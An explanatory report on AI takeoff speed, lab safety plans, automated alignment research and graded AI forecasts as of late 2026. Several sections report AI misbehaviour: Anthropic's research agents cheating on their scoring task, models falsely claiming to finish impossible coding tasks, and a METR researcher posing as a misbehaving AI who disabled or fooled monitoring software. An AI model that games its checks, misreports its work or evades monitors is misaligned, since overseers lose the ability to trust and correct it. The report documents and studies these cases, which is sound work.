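In the week after the new restrictions, OpenAI allocated 59.2% less computing power to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. If these figures are right, Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total beforehand, and the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web concluded in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that the compute "moved rather than stopped".

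The restrictions limited work on a possibly dangerous model, as intended. They would have been a poor way to slow AI progress in general, since researchers could develop new methods on other models and apply them to Astra later. One week's figures aren't enough to measure how much research was lost, but they suggest that a slowdown needs to limit what companies do with the freed compute. OpenAI says that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how that compute is used.

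In May, OpenAI still called its framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its thresholds for self-improvement may therefore change before any model reaches the Critical threshold.

### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

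Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on ability would let companies progress quickly until they reached it, then require them to stop until their safeguards were ready. If self-improvement made AI advance ten times as fast, companies would reach the next limit sooner but still have to stop there. The plan could restrain an intelligence explosion without anyone having to predict when it would start, as long as companies could measure ability reliably.

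Pachocki suggested measuring it by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models use tokens, which are often parts of words.) Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of those probabilities

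Suppose that a model gives one word a probability of 50% and the next a probability of 2%. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.02), or 10%, and the perplexity is its inverse, 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, so a limit would require companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before going below a set value.

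The measure is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate, companies can all use the same texts, and it usually improves smoothly as training compute increases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

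Two models can predict text equally well even if only one can plan a project, use software tools and correct its mistakes. Much of that difference comes from training after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity could leave a model's most important abilities unrestricted. A developer might also be able to game the limit simply by training a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its other skills.

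Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the most serious, because it applies even to companies that follow the rule honestly. A company at the limit could keep improving its models by spending more on reinforcement learning, with little effect on their perplexity. OpenAI moved compute between models within a week in August, so such a shift could happen quickly. The shift might also make AI less safe, since models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes learn to earn rewards by cheating.

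These objections apply only to agreed limits based on perplexity alone. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of how well agents complete long tasks. But METR already struggles to build tests hard enough for the best models, and a limit on self-improvement would also need some measure of research judgement, which is even harder to test.

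## How expectations shape research priorities

An organisation's expectations about takeoff should affect what it works on. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on AI improving without sudden jumps, so its researchers can test safeguards on one generation of models before the next arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do AI research, and want it to do safety research too. MIRI doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time, and now mainly campaigns for a halt. Choices like these can be better evidence of what an organisation expects than its public statements, because staff and chips are expensive. But companies don't always fund the work that their stated expectations call for, as OpenAI's first attempt to automate safety research showed.

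### Google DeepMind's reliance on continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. They call it a research agenda, and it contains no promise to slow down or stop. They plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and make five assumptions about how it will arrive:

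| Assumption | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using roughly today's methods | Design safeguards for today's kind of model |
| AI won't stop improving at human level | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Timelines are uncertain, but such AI could plausibly exist by 2030 | Favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training |
| Automated research could plausibly make progress accelerate | Let AI take on more of the safety work |
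| AI's general abilities won't suddenly jump ahead of the compute and research put in | Test safeguards as models improve, and leave the risks of much stronger AI for later |

The evidence cited for the assumption about acceleration comes from economic models, estimates of *r* and surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. That is high enough to justify preparing for an explosion, even without predicting that one will happen.

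The last assumption, which Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", is compatible with a very fast takeoff because they measure progress against the effort that goes into it rather than calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year and AI improved by ten years' worth, progress would still count as continuous. The assumption rules out only a large jump in general ability from a small increase in compute or research, such as the jump Yudkowsky thought AI might make on crossing a threshold. They argue that such jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. Even on narrow tasks, they say, a model almost never goes from guessing to more than 90% success in one step of scaling.

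If they are wrong about this, several parts of the plan would fail together:

- Researchers could no longer expect a safeguard that worked on one model to work on the next.
- Dangers that they have postponed studying could arrive before anyone was ready. These include superintelligence, AI whose goals drift as it learns, and AI that edits its own internal numbers.
- People might lose the ability to supervise AI even with AI's help. Shah and colleagues think this help could work for a moderately stronger system, but perhaps not for a superintelligent one.
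- Developers couldn't forecast when a model would gain a dangerous ability, and preparing for every possible ability at once would cost too much.

Monitoring and limits on what a model can access would still offer some protection, but engineers would have designed them for a weaker system.

Faster progress could make the plan harder to carry out even without a jump. If new generations of AI arrived every two weeks instead of every six months, AI might do six months' worth of safety testing in those two weeks, but a person who needed a month to understand the results would be two generations behind. Shah and colleagues expect this transition to be a period of elevated risk. They think AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking about AI safety, with each aligned generation helping to align the next.

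Using models to align their successors works only if the models really are aligned. Security measures might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do its best to align its successor.

### From Superalignment to an automated AI researcher

Google DeepMind treats automation as one way to speed up alignment research, whereas OpenAI made automating that research the main goal of its alignment work. If AI makes capability research several times faster, human safety researchers will fall behind unless AI gives them similar help. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warned in November 2026 that faster progress could outpace people's ability to assess risks and test safeguards.

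OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the team's goal as building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company could then run on vast amounts of compute to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive that decade. It aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years, and promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured. To check the automated researcher, the team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to train some models to be misaligned and see whether its tests detected them.

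The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years or something else.

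Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work, and they emphasised testing models in development more than theoretical methods for future ones. Internal politics may also have contributed to the shortage of compute, because Sutskever had voted to fire Altman the previous November. However, one source said the shortage began before the vote.

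OpenAI kept the idea after it disbanded the team. Pachocki says the company's most urgent goal is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment and keep people involved in the self-improvement loop. Its target date for the researcher is March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems.

In 2023 OpenAI wanted an automated researcher for alignment. It now wants one for AI research in general, which could make models more capable as well as safer. How much this helps safety depends on how OpenAI divides the researcher's time and compute. Pachocki says automated research must focus on new alignment methods. The 2023 announcement gave a figure for compute, but he does not.

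OpenAI's expectations seem to affect its choices. Pachocki says the company could make its models better at mathematics research if it tried harder, but he considers self-improvement and automated alignment more urgent.

### Anthropic's automated safety researchers

The Superalignment team had studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents, as described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for AI that is smarter than they are. The weak model acts as a teacher by labelling training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from its labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

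gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the score the student gets when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap between them.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over another five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They recovered 97% of the gap for about $18,000. Anthropic had given each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, which supports Salvaggio's warning about agents that share the same training.

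The agents succeeded at a problem that people had chosen because it had a single, objective score. They could also submit as many answers as they liked and see each score, which made it easier to tailor their methods to the test. Some agents cheated. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

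The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, though another method made the coding results worse. One of the methods, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, improved results by only half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap. The method that reached 97% may therefore never have been tested on the production system.

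A later experiment came closer to real safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents work on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between small models' safety scores and a perfect score. Their methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

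Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This makes the earlier failure to transfer less discouraging, although Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

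The agents also outscored 28 human safety researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours to propose a method and couldn't test and revise it. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

### Whether people can check the helper

An AI that secretly had other goals could sabotage the safety research it was supposed to do. Shah and colleagues think this would be hard to prevent, because people may struggle to verify new research.

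*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no agent were plotting anything. Someone must eventually judge whether the next model is safe enough to use. Testing this directly would mean giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests, and decide what these imply about the model. They have no known correct answers to check these judgements against, and people often get them wrong. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

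Combining the evidence is another problem. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, it could be as high as 1 in 10. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share blind spots, and they could produce far more research than people could check for those blind spots.

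Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily now, but this may get harder as agents take on more difficult research. Physicists had decades to discover that they were wrong about the ether, the medium they thought carried light, but a developer that wrongly judged a model safe might release it before anyone found the mistake.

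Chen and colleagues reply that some alignment work avoids this problem, because researchers can test whether a fix works against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. That is a good reason to automate such work first, but people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide how far to trust a high score.

Wen and colleagues accept that designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck. They hope that a general way for weak models to train strong ones would let developers train agents for research that is hard to score. Bowkis and colleagues think this is one of the most promising approaches, along with breaking hard judgements into smaller ones that people can check, but that both have serious unsolved problems.

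The objection is therefore much stronger against letting AI decide whether its successor is safe than against letting it run safety experiments. A company could delegate the experiments to AI and leave the decision to people, but human judgement would then limit how much safety work could speed up. Capability research is usually easier to score, so it might speed up more. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help both kinds of research about equally at first, because both involve tasks such as writing code, but they don't know whether this will last. If it doesn't, a faster takeoff will leave safety research further behind.

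### Organisations that build no frontier models

For most of its history, MIRI worked on technical alignment research. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to frontier AI development. The change fits its expectation that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence, which would leave little time to use AI helpers safely.

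METR still tests individual models, but increasingly studies what AI does inside companies. Between March and June 2026, METR published a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling on the automation of software engineering and AI research. It also simulated working with models that could complete 200-hour tasks (*Progress Report*, 2026).

In the same period, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled its monitoring software with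 modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

METR now thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale. The change makes sense if the most important AI systems will spend months doing research inside companies before the public sees them, if the public ever sees them at all.

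Forethought concentrates on preparing institutions for an intelligence explosion, which MIRI wants governments to prevent. According to Shah and colleagues, two Forethought researchers, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, think AI will more likely than not produce at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that alignment alone would not be enough, because institutions would also have to deal with new weapons and extreme concentrations of power. Institutions might have to make some decisions about these problems before AI was capable enough to help.

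### Whether the warnings are marketing

Companies that warn about self-improving AI are also trying to build it. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that making AI better at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority at the leading companies. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covers an October study for TIME that examined how the companies were working towards self-improvement despite their warnings. Some critics conclude that the warnings are advertising.

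The companies have commercial reasons to talk about self-improvement. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that some companies that expect a breakthrough soon are raising hundreds of millions in capital. Salvaggio notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that its finding of a twofold speedup came out shortly before Anthropic, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, sold shares to the public.

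A company can also find it convenient to say that it must build an automated alignment researcher to make superintelligence safe, even though the same researcher could bring superintelligence closer. After the broken Superalignment promise, sceptics have good reason to doubt such arguments until they know how much compute the safety work receives.

But marketing doesn't explain everything the companies publish, including weaknesses in their own work. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Anthropic reported that its agents cheated and that the agents' method made no clear difference to a production model. Shah and colleagues say which risks Google DeepMind's plan leaves for later and which assumptions could undermine it. MIRI was also warning about an intelligence explosion long before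 the companies' share sales, when there was little money in the idea.

Safety organisations also have incentives, and one that raises money to study a danger may be too ready to find it. In a progress report for its supporters, METR calls its risk study "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic AI risks so far. But METR also told its donors that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment, and it had earlier published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

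A commercial motive can explain when a company publishes a warning and how dramatic it sounds, but it doesn't make the warning false. Companies could reduce some of the suspicion by publishing how much of their compute goes to safety research and having an auditor check it. They would first have to define what counts, which OpenAI apparently never did for its 20% pledge.

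## How earlier predictions turned out

Over the past few years, people who expected fast AI progress have mostly been closer to right than people who expected slow progress. Predictions of specific dates have been less accurate, and several important dates are still months away. No prediction about takeoff speed can be checked yet, because AI can't yet do AI research without people.

| Made | Prediction or goal | Due | Judge | Result by early December 2026 |
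|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI: solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (goal) | July 2027 | Nobody yet | Open, but very unlikely |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code (forecast) | June to September 2025 | Redwood Research | Missed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: "powerful AI" (forecast) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nobody yet | Open |
| April 2025 | "AI 2027": AI's abilities, business and politics (scenario) | 2025 to 2027 | Its authors | Roughly 70–90% as fast as described |
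| October 2025 | OpenAI: an AI research intern (target) | September 2026 | OpenAI | Declared met |

### OpenAI's two deadlines

In October 2025 OpenAI said its automated research intern would meaningfully speed up its researchers. On 6 September 2026 it reported that it had reached this goal "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition and judged the result itself.

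The September definition is easy to meet. It covers some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't set a success rate, so a system that completed one such task in ten would arguably qualify. The agents often needed human help with tasks that take only four to eight hours, though human interns need help too.

The original test was whether agents made researchers faster. OpenAI's evidence is partly its staff's impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Its count of agent-workdays doesn't settle the question because it measures running time rather than results, as Jungco notes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told Palazzolo, a reporter for The Information, that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown may be biased towards his employer, but METR's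 finding of a large speedup at Anthropic makes the claim easier to believe. OpenAI probably met its goal, at least in a loose sense.

OpenAI is much further from its alignment goal. In July 2023 it gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and it disbanded the team within a year. A fair test of success would be whether researchers outside OpenAI accepted its method as sound. With seven months left, OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. This contrast is consistent with Pachocki's warning that alignment might fall behind, but it doesn't prove that this is happening, because the two goals differ greatly in difficulty.

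### Amodei and 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", and that within twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He didn't specify whose code he meant. In November 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* judged that the 90% prediction had not come true, though it called the situation "somewhat complicated". The website AI Forecast Ledger also marks it as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

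Anthropic's own code is the most favourable case for Amodei. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, eight months after his later deadline. The share had been tiny at the start of 2025, so he was still much closer than someone who expected little change. The second half of the prediction can't really be wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

Even a correct forecast of how much code AI would write would not have shown how much it would speed up research. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's staff were reporting speedups of only 20–40% in autumn 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of their committed code.

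### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's most important dated forecast comes from its March 2025 recommendations to the White House's science and technology office. Redwood Research found that the company's wording varied considerably:

- The blog post about the recommendations stated that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.
- The submission itself stated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
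- Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the blog post cited as its source, stated that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Only the blog post's version is a forecast that could clearly fail. Redwood Research treated it as giving a probability of about 50%, and proposed counting it as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the following: automate AI research almost fully, automate most companies' remote scientific research, or do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The post's author gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

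The author also worked out what would have to happen first if Anthropic was right. Research engineers would be 1.8 times as fast with AI by March 2026 and about five times as fast by September. By then AI would complete 90% of engineering tasks that take a person a few weeks. By December it would automate research engineering almost entirely, and powerful AI would follow in March 2027. The author expected AI progress in December 2026 to be roughly where this timeline put it in March 2026.

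AI sped up research sooner than predicted. Redwood Research itself later estimated that AI was already making Anthropic's engineers about 1.75 times as fast in the spring. If METR's estimate of the acceleration is right, Redwood's formula implies that AI was multiplying researchers' output by roughly four by October, which is not far behind the demanding timeline.

AI is further behind the predictions in working without people. In August Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and in November the company judged its newest model far from able to replace the research staff. Anthropic will therefore probably miss its date. Redwood Research had decided in advance to raise its estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%, even if events kept up with the demanding timeline until June 2026.

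If Anthropic's forecast missed, that would be weak evidence against its judgement, since half of all well-calibrated 50% forecasts fail. How late powerful AI arrived would matter more. If it arrived in 2028, Anthropic would have been more accurate than most forecasters.

### "AI 2027" after twenty months

In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven were about compute, so they averaged by category instead. In August a second self-assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. It left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from counting different predictions.

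| Milestone | "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First $500 billion valuation of an AI developer | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among US companies |
| China combines its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
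| Top company secure against criminal groups and insiders, mid-2026 | Yes | Not against its own AI agents |
| Speedup of software research from AI, end of 2026 | 1.9× | About 2.4×, by the authors' November estimate |

In August the authors thought the speedup from AI was well behind schedule. METR's assessment of Anthropic then led them to raise their estimate above the scenario's figure for the end of the year, and Mowshowitz judged that reality was several months ahead of the scenario on this measure. METR's margin of error is wide enough that the true speedup could still be below 1.9. But the speedup is the milestone that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and an overall grade that averages it with company valuations and Chinese politics can hide a large change in it.

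Lifland and Kokotajlo also used their 65% figure to estimate when the takeoff would happen. The scenario placed it in 2027, between about 21 and 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would happen between 32 and 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The takeoff would then last nearly a year and a half instead of about a year, but the scenario assumed the one-year length, and no measurement since has tested it.

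Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027 if nobody slows it down. Their return to the scenario's year suggests that they are responding to evidence, but also that a few months' news can move such dates by years.

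### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic.

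| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
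| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. Even in 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need new ideas. Forecasters who now expect a similar gap between engineering and research taste could be making the same mistake, although a proof is much easier to check than a choice of research direction.

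Todd blames two errors for his underestimates of AI progress. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks stuck near zero may be about to climb quickly.

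Todd's finding doesn't apply to every question or year. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, and it reached 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Cotra likewise overestimated benchmark scores that year and greatly underestimated revenue. Todd may have overestimated revenue for 2026, which he expected to be $225 billion. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

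Calling company leaders "slightly too optimistic" is also generous. Todd's rule is that what they predicted for the next six months took between six and 18 months. A delay of up to a year hardly matters for a product launch, but if longer forecasts slipped by the same factor of three, the powerful AI predicted about two years ahead, "by early 2027", could come as late as 2031.

### Which predictions people remember

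AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades every prediction it makes. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

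The two records use different questions and judges, so we can't conclude that quiet forecasters are more than twice as accurate. But people repeat a prediction because it is extreme, and extreme predictions usually fail more often. Someone who knew only the famous predictions would think AI generally disappoints, which is the opposite of what Todd found with fuller sets of forecasts.

People also remember striking successes. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. The critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". One such success isn't enough to tell skill from luck, because so many people make bold predictions about AI that some will come true by chance. "AI 2027" is better evidence of skill because it made many predictions at once and its misses were published.

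### Why takeoff speed is still untested

Two people could have correctly predicted every benchmark score and revenue figure so far and still disagree about takeoff. One might expect research to keep speeding up once AI does all of it, while the other expects a shortage of compute for experiments to limit it. Nothing that has happened so far would show who is right. Correct forecasts of the share of code written by AI wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because coding is only one input to research.

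The successful forecasts of fast progress are also less independent of each other than they look. Most of the forecasts in Todd's comparison cover the same 18 months, and many of the results are explained by the faster trend continuing. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have done well over that period, whether or not they understood self-improvement well.

The early acceleration provides the closest thing to a test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In the spring, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's later figure of about two suggests that both were too low. This counts in favour of the view that self-improvement will matter soon, but people were still choosing the experiments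 during this period, and the figure doesn't show whether each gain will make the next one easier.

A few predictions concern the recursive self-improvement (RSI) loop itself. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the researcher Davidad guessed that by December 2026 "the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed". That now looks wrong, at least at Anthropic, if a closed loop means one that runs without people. The guess also didn't cover how fast the loop would run once closed. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade.

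In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also guessed that it would still be hard at the end of the year to be confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. That guess has held up.
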